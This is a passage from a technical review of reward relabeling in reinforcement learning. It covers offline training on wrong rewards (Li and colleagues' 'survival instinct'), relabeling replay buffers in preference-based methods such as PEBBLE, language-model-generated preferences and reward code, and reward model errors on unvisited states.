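where σ is the uncertainty about its reward and ρ is high if the current policy tends to go from there to transitions with high estimated values. The calculation of ρ also takes into account how common a transition is in the data, in case the value estimates are wrong. A transition with ρ = 0.02 and σ = 0.5 has a score of 0.004. One with σ = 1 but ρ = 0.001 has a score of 0.0005, because its reward is more uncertain but it rarely leads anywhere valuable.

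The experiments used exact rewards from simulators, which are less noisy than human judgments. The table shows the share of states that had to be labeled for the policy to reach 95% of the return it achieves with full labeling.

| Task | Full score | Uncertainty only | ρ only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
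| Running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

For the large maze, 0.15% of the 4 million transitions is roughly 6,000 labels. Choosing what to label by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing at random in the mazes, where many uncertain states are far from any good route. In tests on the medium maze and the running robot with two other offline algorithms, choosing at random took 4 to 14 times as many labels as choosing by the full score to reach 90% of the return obtained with all labels.

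## When offline training ignores the new reward

Correct new reward labels can still have little effect on an offline agent. In the previous section, a simulated robot hopped almost as well as an expert after training on expert data with every reward set to zero. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) showed that this happens on many datasets, and that some algorithms perform well even when every reward has the wrong sign. The paper attributes this to pessimism, which keeps the agent within the stored data, where there may be too little variation for the reward to change much of what the agent learns.

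### Training on wrong rewards

Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in stored data in three ways:

- **Zero:** every step has a reward of 0.
- **Random:** each step has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1.
- **Negated:** each step has its true reward with the sign reversed.

The experiments trained five offline algorithms on these data: conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL), the decision transformer, and two algorithms proven to be pessimistic, ATAC and PSPI. ATAC and PSPI push the critic toward low values for the current policy that still fit the data. Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL, a public collection for comparing offline algorithms, and 15 came from Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. Including tuning, the experiments took about 16,000 training runs.

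The table shows ATAC's results on D4RL's hopping robot, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Imitation means copying the recorded actions without using any reward.

| Data | Average score in the data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
| Medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Medium-replay | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
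| Medium-expert | 65 | 54 | 104 | 106 | 92 | 90 |
| Expert | 109 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

The true reward is higher when the robot stays upright and moves forward, so the negated reward penalises both. Even so, the robot trained on medium data with negated rewards stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 808 when trained with the true reward.

PSPI gave broadly similar results, and changing the reward barely affected the decision transformer. IQL and CQL were more sensitive to it. On expert data for the hopping robot, CQL scored 101 with the true reward and 1 when every reward was set to zero.

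Li and colleagues removed the steps in which the robot fell from the data with wrong rewards, because otherwise falling would count as staying within the data. Deleting these steps but keeping the true reward raised ATAC's score on random data from 6 to 19, so much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards in that row comes from the deletion. The deletion can also lower scores. On medium data for a walking robot, CQL scored 81 with the original data, 2 with zero rewards, and 2 with the true reward after the deletion.

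Second, the researchers tuned up to four settings for each dataset and reward, and picked the best by its true score in trial runs. A developer who had only the wrong rewards could not choose settings this way.

### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for other steps. Once the agent has the key, it can stay there for a reward of 0.

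The dataset contains 100 copies of the best route to the key and 400 copies of a route that touches lava. Touching lava ended the episode, while the episodes that reached the key ran to the end. A policy trained by imitation follows the more common route into the lava. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm, reached the key by the best route with the true reward and with all three wrong rewards.

PEVI keeps a table of values and works backward from the last step. For each recorded action, it averages the reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts β/√n, where n is the number of records and β sets the strength of the penalty. A state with no recorded action at that point in the episode gets a floor value lower than any return the agent could earn from there.

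Suppose the lava episodes end after 10 steps and β is 1. No record shows what happens after the lava, so the state there gets the floor value. With ten steps left, Li and colleagues' formula sets the floor at −11 for zero rewards. The small penalties along the way, 0.05 per step with 400 records, bring the route's value to −11.5. The key route has 100 records per step, so it loses 0.1 at each of its 20 steps and has a value of −2. The same calculation for the other rewards gives:

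| Reward in the data | Value of the lava route | Value of the key route |
|---|---|---|
| True | −22.6 | −1.1 |
| Zero | −11.5 | −2.0 |
| Random | −6.5 | 8.0 |
| Negated | −11.4 | −2.9 |

The negated reward is 1 for touching lava and −1 for reaching the key in the relabeled records. This changes each value by only about 1, far too little to offset the floor.

### Pessimism as a constraint

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes return under the recorded rewards, among policies that never reach a state-action pair missing from the data. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. Their proof covers ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not IQL or CQL. It assumes that the data include everything the best policy would do.

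The proof relies on the data containing no information about rewards outside them. A pessimistic algorithm has to perform well under every reward function that matches the recorded rewards, including one with a huge penalty for leaving the data. The constraint to stay within the data also applies to the whole future, so imitation can violate it. In the grid world, imitation takes a recorded action at every step and still ends up at the lava, where the records stop.

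The recorded reward therefore chooses only among the policies that stay within the data. If all of those policies are good, any reward will do. Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias. For a set of possible wrong rewards r̃, the data are 1/ε-positively biased if, up to a small tolerance,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε

for every r̃ in the set and every policy π that is the best under r̃ while staying within the data. J is the return under the true reward, and π* is the best policy under the true reward. A small ε means that even the worst choice of r̃ costs little. Data from an optimal policy have ε = 0, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally.

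Data from poor policies can also have this bias if longer episodes tend to be better. The hopping robot's episodes end when it falls, so the long episodes are those where it hopped well. In the medium data, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The Meta-World data have a similar pattern because a success ends the episode with a marker that the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever, while a failure is cut off after 500 steps.

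To estimate the bias, Li and colleagues train on the three wrong rewards and use the lowest resulting return:

estimated bias = J* / max( J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0 )

J* is an estimate of the best possible return. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results for the hopping robot give an estimate of about 12 for the medium data, 1.9 for the medium-replay data, and infinity for the expert data.

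### When the data oppose the new reward

Li and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic offline algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased, so good data can compensate for wrong labels. They also find that data biased against the user's wishes can prevent the algorithm from learning what the user wants, even when the labels are correct. They warn that offline learning can reproduce social biases in the data, and that relabeling with a different reward does not easily remove them.

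The grid world illustrates this second conclusion. Suppose the developers learn that the lava is harmless and now want the agent to touch it rather than fetch the key. The negated reward is then the correct label, but an agent trained with PEVI still fetches the key. This does not contradict the first conclusion, because the data do not cover what the agent would do after touching the lava. Similarly, if the hopping robot's developers wanted it to stop moving forward, the negated reward would be a reasonable label, but ATAC's score of 92 shows that the robot would keep hopping forward. An agent trained this way could also keep using a means to an end that is no longer rewarded.

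Changing which records are in the data may work better than changing their labels. Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, deleted every step that broke a safety rule, and trained ATAC on the rest without giving it any information about the rules. It stayed within the safety limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task, which could also use the deleted steps, stayed within the limit on 7. On four tasks that involved moving in circles, however, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six.

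### Why wider coverage makes the reward matter more

When the data contain many kinds of behaviour, a policy can stay within them and still behave well or badly, so training needs the reward to distinguish the two. The medium-replay data for the hopping robot come from many versions of a policy, and ATAC's score fell from 102 with the true reward to between 48 and 77 with the wrong ones. Episodes for another D4RL robot always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. On that robot's medium-expert data, ATAC scored 92 with the true reward and between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones, while imitation scored 68.

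Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how much a new reward can change the learned behaviour when the data is varied. They recorded 1,000 random episodes of a cart with a pole attached, trained reward models on preferences for three behaviours, and relabeled the same data for each.

| Preferred behaviour | Steps out of 200 in the stored data | Steps out of 200 after training |
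|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counterclockwise | 72 | 190 |

In the pole task, opposite preferences produced opposite behaviour, whereas negating the hopping robot's reward did not. The random data included the pole moving in both directions, and no episode ended early.

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, built datasets specifically for relabeling. In their method, ExORL, an agent first collects data without any task reward, usually by seeking out novel or varied states. A program then relabels the data with a task's reward function, and an offline algorithm trains on the result. Training on one dataset of a million steps from a simulated walking robot nearly solved standing and walking, but running was further from the best possible performance.

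The researchers compared these data with the replay buffer of an agent that had learned only to stand. They relabeled both datasets with rewards for standing, walking, running and flipping. Training on the exploratory data gave scores 106% higher on average. This comparison is close to what happens when developers change an agent's reward.

Data collected with a novelty bonus added to the standing reward also worked for walking. The same approach failed when the data came from running forward and the new task was running backward. Mixing in exploratory data worked better. When it made up a quarter of the dataset, performance on the new tasks was almost as good as with exploratory data alone.

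These results used TD3, an off-policy algorithm with no protection against actions outside the data. On exploratory data, TD3 beat three algorithms designed for offline learning. A version of TD3 that penalizes departures from the recorded actions performed best on data from a single task but transferred poorly to other tasks. This fits the walker2d sharing experiment, in which data from running made a pessimistic algorithm worse at jumping.

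More exploration is not always better. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, random actions produced better data than the exploration methods, which moved the arm out of its workspace. Li and colleagues add that varied data can hurt when the reward is poor, because it does less to make up for the reward's errors. Wide coverage is therefore most useful when a program can compute the new reward exactly, and riskier when the labels come from an unreliable reward model.

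### Benchmarks that do not test the reward

Many studies judge a relabeling method by the score of the policy it produces. Shin and colleagues checked whether these scores depend on the reward. They trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR) on 17 D4RL datasets, using the true rewards, all zeros, or the dataset's average reward at every step. On 12 of the 17 datasets, the policy trained with the best uninformative reward either beat the one trained with the true rewards or stayed within the researchers' threshold of a 20% loss in score.

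AWR imitates recorded actions, weighting each by exp((R − V)/β), where R is the return that followed the action, V is the estimated value of the state, and β is a constant. If all rewards are zero, R and V are both zero, every weight is 1, and the algorithm becomes plain imitation. A constant positive reward gives more weight to actions after which the episode lasts longer, so the algorithm can still learn which behaviour was good from when episodes end.

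The table compares these uninformative rewards with rewards learned from preferences. It uses Shin and colleagues' scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Dataset | Zero reward | Constant reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, medium | 95 | 97 | 103 |
| Hopping robot, medium | 83 | 104 | 94 |
| Small maze | 10 | 13 | 94 |
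| Medium maze | −11 | −16 | 86 |

A score of 94 is evidence that the reward model learned something useful in the small maze, but not on the hopping robot, where a constant reward did better. The maze data come from a ball moving between random points, so imitating them does not lead to the goal.

Several relabeling results in the previous section come from the same hopping and walking robots. Policies trained on Hu and colleagues' penalised labels, for instance, scored higher than policies trained on the true rewards, which is hard to explain if the score measures label accuracy. These experiments can show that a method produces good policies from a given dataset, but they are weak evidence that its labels are right or that it would work on data that did not already favour the desired behaviour.

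### The wrong-reward control test

Li and colleagues recommend training each offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. If the scores are similar, the dataset cannot show whether a relabeling method produced good labels. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) used this test to screen new datasets in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded the replay buffers of agents learning Meta-World tasks and stopped when the agents succeeded about half the time. They then trained IQL on each dataset with the true reward and with wrong ones.

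The table shows success rates on five of the tasks. The last two columns use rewards learned from 500 comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward. An ordinary reward model learns from separate pairs of clips, while Choi and colleagues' method places each clip in a ranked list, which yields about 11 pairs per comparison. Their method also replaces the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear function.

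| Task | True reward | Zero | Negated | Ordinary reward model | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 93% | 1% | 0% | 10% | 52% |
| Sweeping | 98% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 78% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 79% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| Pulling a lever | 98% | 1% | 0% | 51% | 96% |
| Opening a drawer | 100% | 26% | 0% | 98% | 99% |

On the task of sweeping into a hole, the ordinary reward model did no better than the control, which set all rewards to zero. More complex preference-based methods, which researchers had mostly tested on D4RL, rarely beat the ordinary reward model on the new datasets.

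The test result depends on the dataset and the algorithm, so it may not hold for the task in general. In Li and colleagues' data for closing a box, which came from a scripted policy with and without added noise, IQL succeeded 58% of the time with the true reward and 54% with all rewards set to zero. On the hopping robot's medium data, zero rewards raised ATAC's score from 85 to 94 and lowered CQL's from 85 to 55. A fair test therefore uses the same algorithm as the relabeling experiment and treats the ends of episodes the same way in every run, since deleting them alone can change the score.

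Later studies evaluate their methods differently. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Choi and colleagues' datasets because training with random or constant rewards does not work on them. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, still use D4RL, but test both how well their reward models predict preferences and how well the trained policies perform. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) also uses D4RL, and measures both the policy's score and the correlation between its inferred rewards and the true ones.

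Developers could run a similar test after changing an agent's reward by training one policy on the new labels and another on the same labels negated, then comparing the actions the two policies choose in stored states. This requires no new interaction with the environment. If the actions are nearly the same, the data are determining the behaviour, and more accurate labels are unlikely to change it. The developers would then need to collect different data, delete some of the old records, or use a less pessimistic algorithm.

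## Relabeling the replay buffer after each reward model update

A reward model that learns from comparisons while the agent trains can change dozens or hundreds of times. Each change leaves the replay buffer full of rewards from earlier versions, so relabeling it once, as developers can after a single reward change, is not enough. Freezing the model early would keep the rewards from going out of date, but an agent can learn to exploit a frozen model's errors, so researchers usually keep collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour.

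Suppose a four-legged robot sometimes walks and sometimes rears up on its hind legs. The first reward model, trained on a few comparisons, gives 0.5 per step for walking and 0.8 for rearing. After more comparisons, it gives 0.7 for walking and 0.2 for rearing. The buffer holds 100,000 steps with old labels and 20,000 with new ones, and the two behaviours are equally common in both. Without relabeling, the critic learns from an average reward of 0.53 for walking and 0.70 for rearing, so the robot keeps rearing up even though the current model gives walking a much higher reward.

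### Two early solutions

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using on-policy algorithms, but they still had to adjust TRPO, the algorithm for their simulated robots. TRPO limits how far the policy can move in each update, which normally keeps the agent exploring. When the reward changes during training, the agent can end up exploring too little, so the researchers tuned the bonus for varied actions. The larger drawback of on-policy algorithms is that the agent constantly needs new experience. Lee and colleagues argue that this also increases the number of comparisons people have to make.

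Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, instead used a form of deep Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm. Their buffer holds up to a million of the agent's steps, plus recordings of a human expert, but stores no rewards. The current reward model computes the rewards each time the program draws a batch. The reward model stays fixed for 100,000 steps, then trains on new comparisons, and this cycle repeats 500 times.

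Relabeling also avoids mixing rewards on different scales. Like Christiano and colleagues, the researchers rescale the reward model's output, in this case every 100,000 steps, so without relabeling, rewards stored in different cycles would not be comparable.

However, the program does store replay priorities, and it refreshes a record's priority only when it draws that record. In each cycle, it makes 25,000 updates with 32 records each, or 800,000 draws from a buffer of about a million records. The program therefore misses at least 45% of the records each cycle, and their priorities still reflect an older reward model.

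The table shows final scores for this approach, without the expert recordings, and for Christiano and colleagues' on-policy method. For both, a program generated the comparisons from the game's true score.

| Game | Off-policy, 6,800 comparisons | On-policy, 5,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
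| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The off-policy method did much better on two games and much worse on two others. Off-policy learning could therefore work with a changing reward model, but these scores do not show that it was better overall.

### PEBBLE step by step

Unlike Ibarz and colleagues, Lee and colleagues store rewards and overwrite them. Their algorithm, PEBBLE, works as follows:

1. **Explore without a task.** For the first 10,000 steps, soft actor-critic trains only on the novelty reward, which is the logarithm of the distance to the state's k-th nearest neighbour in the buffer.
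2. **Choose clips to compare.** The program draws many pairs of clips from the agent's past behaviour and keeps the pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference is closest to 50–50. Clips last 50 steps in walking and running tasks and 10 steps in robot-arm tasks.
3. **Ask the teacher.** A person or a program picks the better clip in each pair, and the program adds the answer to a growing set of preference pairs.
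4. **Fit the reward model.** Three networks train on the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each network's output for a step is between −1 and 1.
5. **Relabel the buffer.** The program replaces every stored reward with the new model's prediction.
6. **Act and train.** The agent takes more steps, which the program labels with the current model, while soft actor-critic trains on the buffer.

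Step 6 repeats until the next feedback session, when the program returns to step 2.

The exploration data give the teacher varied clips to compare, whereas a random policy mostly produces twitching that is hard to judge. Once relabeled, they also become training data for the task itself. An on-policy algorithm can use them only for the comparisons. Relabeling does not reset the critic, however, so when the first feedback session begins, the critic still has the values it learned for novelty.

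### How well PEBBLE worked

In most of the experiments, a program acted as the teacher and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers ran each experiment ten times. They compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their own version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses a newer on-policy algorithm.

The first three tasks required a cheetah-like robot to run, a two-legged robot to walk and a four-legged robot to walk. PEBBLE learned from 400, 700 or 1,400 comparisons, and Preference PPO learned from 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

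The other six tasks used a robot arm, for example to open a door or press a button, with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic on all six and beat Preference PPO, even when Preference PPO had more comparisons.

These results do not isolate the effect of relabeling, because the two methods also differ in their exploration phase, their choice of clips and their learning algorithm. Adding the exploration phase to Preference PPO improved its performance on both walking tasks.

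The researchers tested relabeling separately on the four-legged robot, Quadruped-walk, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs. With relabeling alone, the algorithm performed much better than it did with stale rewards, and adding the exploration phase sped up learning and improved final performance. This is direct evidence that relabeling helps, but it comes from one simulated robot and a teacher that never made mistakes. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a later benchmark in which both PEBBLE and Christiano and colleagues' method performed much worse when the simulated teacher's answers were noisy.

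Lee and colleagues also gave feedback themselves, teaching a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. These numbers are only roughly comparable because each team supplied its own feedback and had no numerical score for a backflip.

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than their own authors. In Muslimani and Taylor's study with 16 participants, their extension of PEBBLE did about as well with human teachers as with a simulated one at swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart.

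### Leaving some labels frozen

That extension, called SDP, first trains the reward model to predict zero for the 50,000 steps of poor behaviour. It then adds those steps to the agent's buffer and continues with ordinary feedback. Performance suffered when those steps kept their zero labels.

Muslimani and Taylor ran this test on a two-legged walking robot that trained for half a million steps, so the frozen records made up only about a tenth of the data by the end. The teacher gave numerical ratings. Unlike comparisons, ratings fix a zero point for the reward model, so a drifting scale is probably not why the frozen zeros hurt.

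Their explanation is that freezing preserves the errors in the zero labels, whereas relabeling reduces them as the reward model improves. The true rewards for random behaviour were close to zero, but small differences between them could still matter. For example, some random movements bring the robot closer to standing. If all of them are labeled zero, the critic can't learn this early in training, when the agent has little other guidance.

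Two other tests show that relabeling depends on a good reward model:

- **Skipping the reward model's early training.** The researchers stored the zero-labeled steps in the buffer and then ran ordinary PEBBLE. The walking robot scored 104, about a quarter of the full method's score.
- **Starting with good behaviour.** When the initial steps came from a fully trained agent and still had zero labels, SDP failed. The reward model had learned that good behaviour was worth nothing, so relabeling with that model could not fix the labels at first.

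### How often to relabel and what it costs

Relabeling less often than the reward model changes would leave a mixture of old and new rewards in the buffer, as in the example of the rearing robot. Lee and colleagues did not vary the relabeling schedule separately from the feedback schedule, so their experiments do not show how much delay an agent can tolerate.

As shown earlier, relabeling the whole buffer can take far less computation than computing rewards for each batch, as Ibarz and colleagues do. The size of the difference depends on the settings. Computing rewards for each batch takes

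K × u × B

rewards between changes, where K is the number of steps between them, u is the number of training updates per step, and B is the number of records in a batch. The table compares the two for a buffer of a million records, assuming one update per step for PEBBLE.

| Setting | K | u | B | Rewards per change, computed on sampling | Rewards per change, whole buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
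| Atari games | 100,000 | 1/4 | 32 | 0.8 million | 1 million |
| PEBBLE, walking and running | 20,000 | 1 | 1,024 | 20 million | 1 million |
| PEBBLE, easier arm tasks | 2,400 | 1 | 512 | 1.2 million | 1 million |
| PEBBLE, harder arm tasks | 4,800 | 1 | 512 | 2.5 million | 1 million |

The two approaches take about the same amount of computation for the Atari games and the easier arm tasks. The Atari figure is an underestimate because some of the training targets use three rewards instead of one.

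The total number of rewards computed when relabeling the whole buffer grows roughly with the square of the number of feedback sessions, because each session relabels a larger buffer than the last. On the four-legged robot, a budget of 1,400 comparisons gives 20 sessions of 70 each, and relabeling computes about 4 million rewards in total. During the same period, soft actor-critic trains on about 400 million sampled records, so relabeling adds around 1% to the number of records processed.

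The largest budget for the harder arm tasks is 50,000 comparisons, spread over about 390 sessions. If the buffer kept every step, relabeling would compute about 370 million rewards, compared with about 960 million records sampled for training. The review's complaint that relabeling takes a lot of computation therefore applies much more to runs with many feedback sessions than to short ones. Even then, relabeling a record takes less computation than training on one, because relabeling only runs the reward networks, while training also computes updates to the critic and the policy.

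### Preferences from a language model

A program that compares clips using the true reward is convenient for experiments, but it only works if someone can write down that reward. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the program with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The method converts each clip into text that lists the positions of the gripper, the object and the target, then prompts the model to choose the clip that makes better progress on the task. The rest of the method follows PEBBLE, including relabeling the buffer after each update to the reward model.

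Replacing the teacher directly with the language model failed. On the button-pressing task, the model's answers agreed with the true reward only 58% of the time, and the agent performed poorly throughout training. Early in training, both clips in a pair usually show failures, such as one arm drifting up and another drifting back, and it is hard to tell which is closer to success.

The researchers make two changes. First, they ask the model about each pair twice, swapping the order of the clips, and discard the pair if the answers conflict. This removes pairs for which the model picks whichever clip comes first. Second, they ask the model to write an imagined clip that starts in the same state as the better clip but gets closer to the goal. The imagined clip and the real one become a new preference pair. Imagined clips contain no actions and may be physically impossible, so the researchers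 use them only to train the reward model and never add them to the replay buffer.

The table shows how often the model's labels for real clips agreed with the true reward, with the imagined clips in use throughout.

| Task | Agreement, asking once | Agreement, asking twice | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 63% | 72% | 37% |
| Opening a door | 60% | 65% | 38% |
| Unlocking a door | 66% | 72% | 34% |
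| Pulling a handle | 61% | 68% | 37% |

These labels were accurate enough to train useful policies. Across eight robot-arm tasks, with 2,000 queries and five runs per task, the method performed about as well overall as PEBBLE with a perfect teacher, although it learned more slowly on some tasks. On pressing a button and opening a drawer, it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Removing the imagined clips reduced performance the most.

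Agreement with the true reward may understate the quality of the labels, because the true reward always favors one clip, even when the two are almost equally good. The larger GPT-4o labeled more accurately on the drawer task and more often rated two clips as equal, but it cost about 20 times as much. Both models are old as of late 2026, so current models would probably do better.

### Relabeling the preferences

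Relabeling the buffer does not correct the preference pairs. If the language model mislabels a pair early in training, the pair stays in the reward model's training data and affects every later version of the rewards.

People's answers have a related problem because their standards change. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) studied 50 people who rated agents continuously while the agents learned three games, including bowling and hide-and-seek. They often gave similar behaviour very different ratings. Ji and Chen suggest that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to pursue the goal. A reward model trained to predict the raw ratings has to fit both standards at once.

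The method compares only ratings that are close together in time. It turns ten consecutive rated clips, covering about five seconds, into 45 preference pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie.

A second version also reduces variation between people. It trains a separate reward model for each person, relabels the preference pairs by a vote of all the models, and trains a shared reward model on the relabeled pairs. After the people stop giving feedback, the agent continues from its saved networks and replay buffer, with the reward model supplying the reward. When the feedback was of good quality, the first version outperformed models that predict ratings directly. The voting version was more reliable across people, and in the more complex games it outperformed agents trained on expert-designed rewards.

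### Reward functions that a language model rewrites

A language model can also write the reward function itself as code. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train agents for a car-racing game. In each round, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions from a short description of the goal, and a filter keeps five. One agent trains on each of the five, and GPT-4.1 compares the agents in pairs using video and driving data. A person then comments on the winner, and GPT-4o revises the winner's reward function for the next round. The main experiment had four rounds.

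Agents in later rounds start from scratch but also train on data from the previous round's winner. A second buffer holds 100,000 of the winner's transitions and supplies 20% of each batch. The main buffer holds up to a million transitions, so once it is full, the program draws each of the winner's transitions about 2.5 times as often as each one in the main buffer.

Ma and colleagues do not state whether the program recomputes the rewards in the older data. It could recompute them if the buffer keeps the observations that the reward code needs. Their algorithm uses seven-step returns, so any stored returns would need recomputing too.

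If the old rewards were kept, a fifth of the rewards in every batch would measure success at the previous round's objective. The damage would depend on how much the language model changed the reward function. The researchers told it to limit its changes, and its reward functions had similar components. After the researchers adjusted the components' weights, the functions correlated almost perfectly with the best one. Stale rewards would therefore differ from new ones mainly in how heavily they weighted things such as speed and collisions.

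The researchers tested the value of the older data by training agents on each of five final reward functions, with and without the second buffer, for the full 1,500 epochs, or 9 million training steps. The older data often helped early on, but the agents ended up driving similarly. Early gains matter because agents train for only 300 epochs in each round. For the final evaluation, the researchers trained the agents without the older data. The test does not compare recomputed rewards with old ones, but it suggests that the rewards in the second buffer, whether old or recomputed, did no lasting harm.

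In ten runs of the whole system, all ten final agents stayed within limits on collisions and leaving the track, and three finished in better positions on average than GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with an expert-designed reward. Without the human comments, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits. GPT-4.1's choices agreed with those of experienced players 74% of the time, and the players agreed with each other 79% of the time. With video alone, GPT-4.1's agreement with the players fell to 63%.

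Before training, the filter checks each new reward function by counting how many stored pairs from earlier rounds it ranks in the same order as GPT-4.1 did. In a later analysis, this count predicted which agents GPT-4.1 would prefer only once there were about 100 stored pairs. The main experiment collected ten pairs per round, so the filter probably contributed little.

### Learning without a reward model

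Some methods fit the Q-function to preferences directly, so the buffer contains no rewards to relabel. One of them, inverse preference learning, rearranges the Bellman target. If Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted value V of the next state, then the Q-function implies a reward for each transition:

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

The program adds up these implied rewards over each clip, puts the sums into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the Q-function until its predictions fit the labels.

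Outdated values can still distort implied rewards. In the key-and-door example, the door has a value of 1 and the key 0.9, so the implied reward for taking the key is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If new comparisons lower the door's value to 0 but none involve the key, the key's Q-value stays at 0.9 and its implied reward rises to 0.9, as if people had started to value the key for its own sake. Correcting this requires comparisons that include the key, or a penalty that pulls implied rewards toward zero.

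Other methods learn action values from ratings. Deep TAMER learns to predict a person's rating of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The person is supposed to consider long-term results, so the prediction serves as a Q-function. Muslimani and Taylor compared Deep TAMER with a version of PEBBLE that learns a reward model from ratings, and with that version plus SDP.

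| Task | Deep TAMER | PEBBLE with ratings | PEBBLE with ratings and SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 33 | 363 | 931 |
| Running | 31 | 522 | 863 |
| Walking on four legs | 74 | 544 | 777 |

Deep TAMER did far worse on all three tasks, though the researchers had to adapt it to continuous actions, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Its ratings can also become outdated in a way that relabeling cannot fix. If a person praised the agent for taking the key because it opened a valuable door, the rating is wrong once the door is worthless. Updating the reward function for the door does not correct the rating, so the person has to rate the action again.

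A third group of methods learns the policy directly from preferences. According to *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, one such method keeps a probability distribution over policies and updates it after each comparison. This method relies on a measure of distance between trajectories, which limits it to problems with few state variables. Other methods rank whole policies by comparing the trajectories they produce. They do not need a distance measure, but they cannot reuse old comparisons, so they need more of them.

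## Reward model errors on states outside the training data

To relabel a replay buffer, the reward model has to assign a reward to every stored step, including behaviour that people never compared. People usually compare a few hundred or a few thousand pairs of clips, and more of those clips show good behaviour as the agent improves, so the model has to extrapolate to the rest of the buffer. Good performance by the agent is only weak evidence that these extrapolations are accurate, because the agent may no longer visit the states where they are wrong.

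### Training a fresh agent on a frozen reward model

A stricter test is to freeze the reward model and use it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent starts with random behaviour, so it needs accurate rewards for both poor and good behaviour. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They call it relearning failure when the new agent does badly on the true reward even though the original agent did well.

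The original agents learned much as in PEBBLE, including relabeling the buffer after every update, but without the exploration phase. Each run had 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds of feedback, and a program answered them using the true reward. The researchers varied only how long the agent trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps (1 million in total) to 160,000 steps (8 million in total). For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five fresh agents on each model.

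Longer training improved the original agents but made the fresh ones worse. In a run with 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range of true reward. In a run with 8 million steps, most clips came from an agent that already ran well, so the reward model had few examples of the transition from bad to good running. The researchers hypothesize that fresh agents did worse because they have to make this transition. The effect did not appear in a small grid world, where fresh agents did well however long the original had trained.

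An old buffer contains much of the poor behaviour that a fresh agent produces, so its labels probably have the same weakness. The original agents may have avoided this problem because they learned to run under earlier versions of the reward model, when the comparisons still covered poor running.

### False rewards in an unvisited room

McKinney and colleagues also built a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns its reward by staying in the inside room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so few comparisons involved the outside room. Some reward models then wrongly gave high rewards to outside cells.

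Some fresh agents trained on a single reward network did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks instead, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging made little difference to the original agents, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

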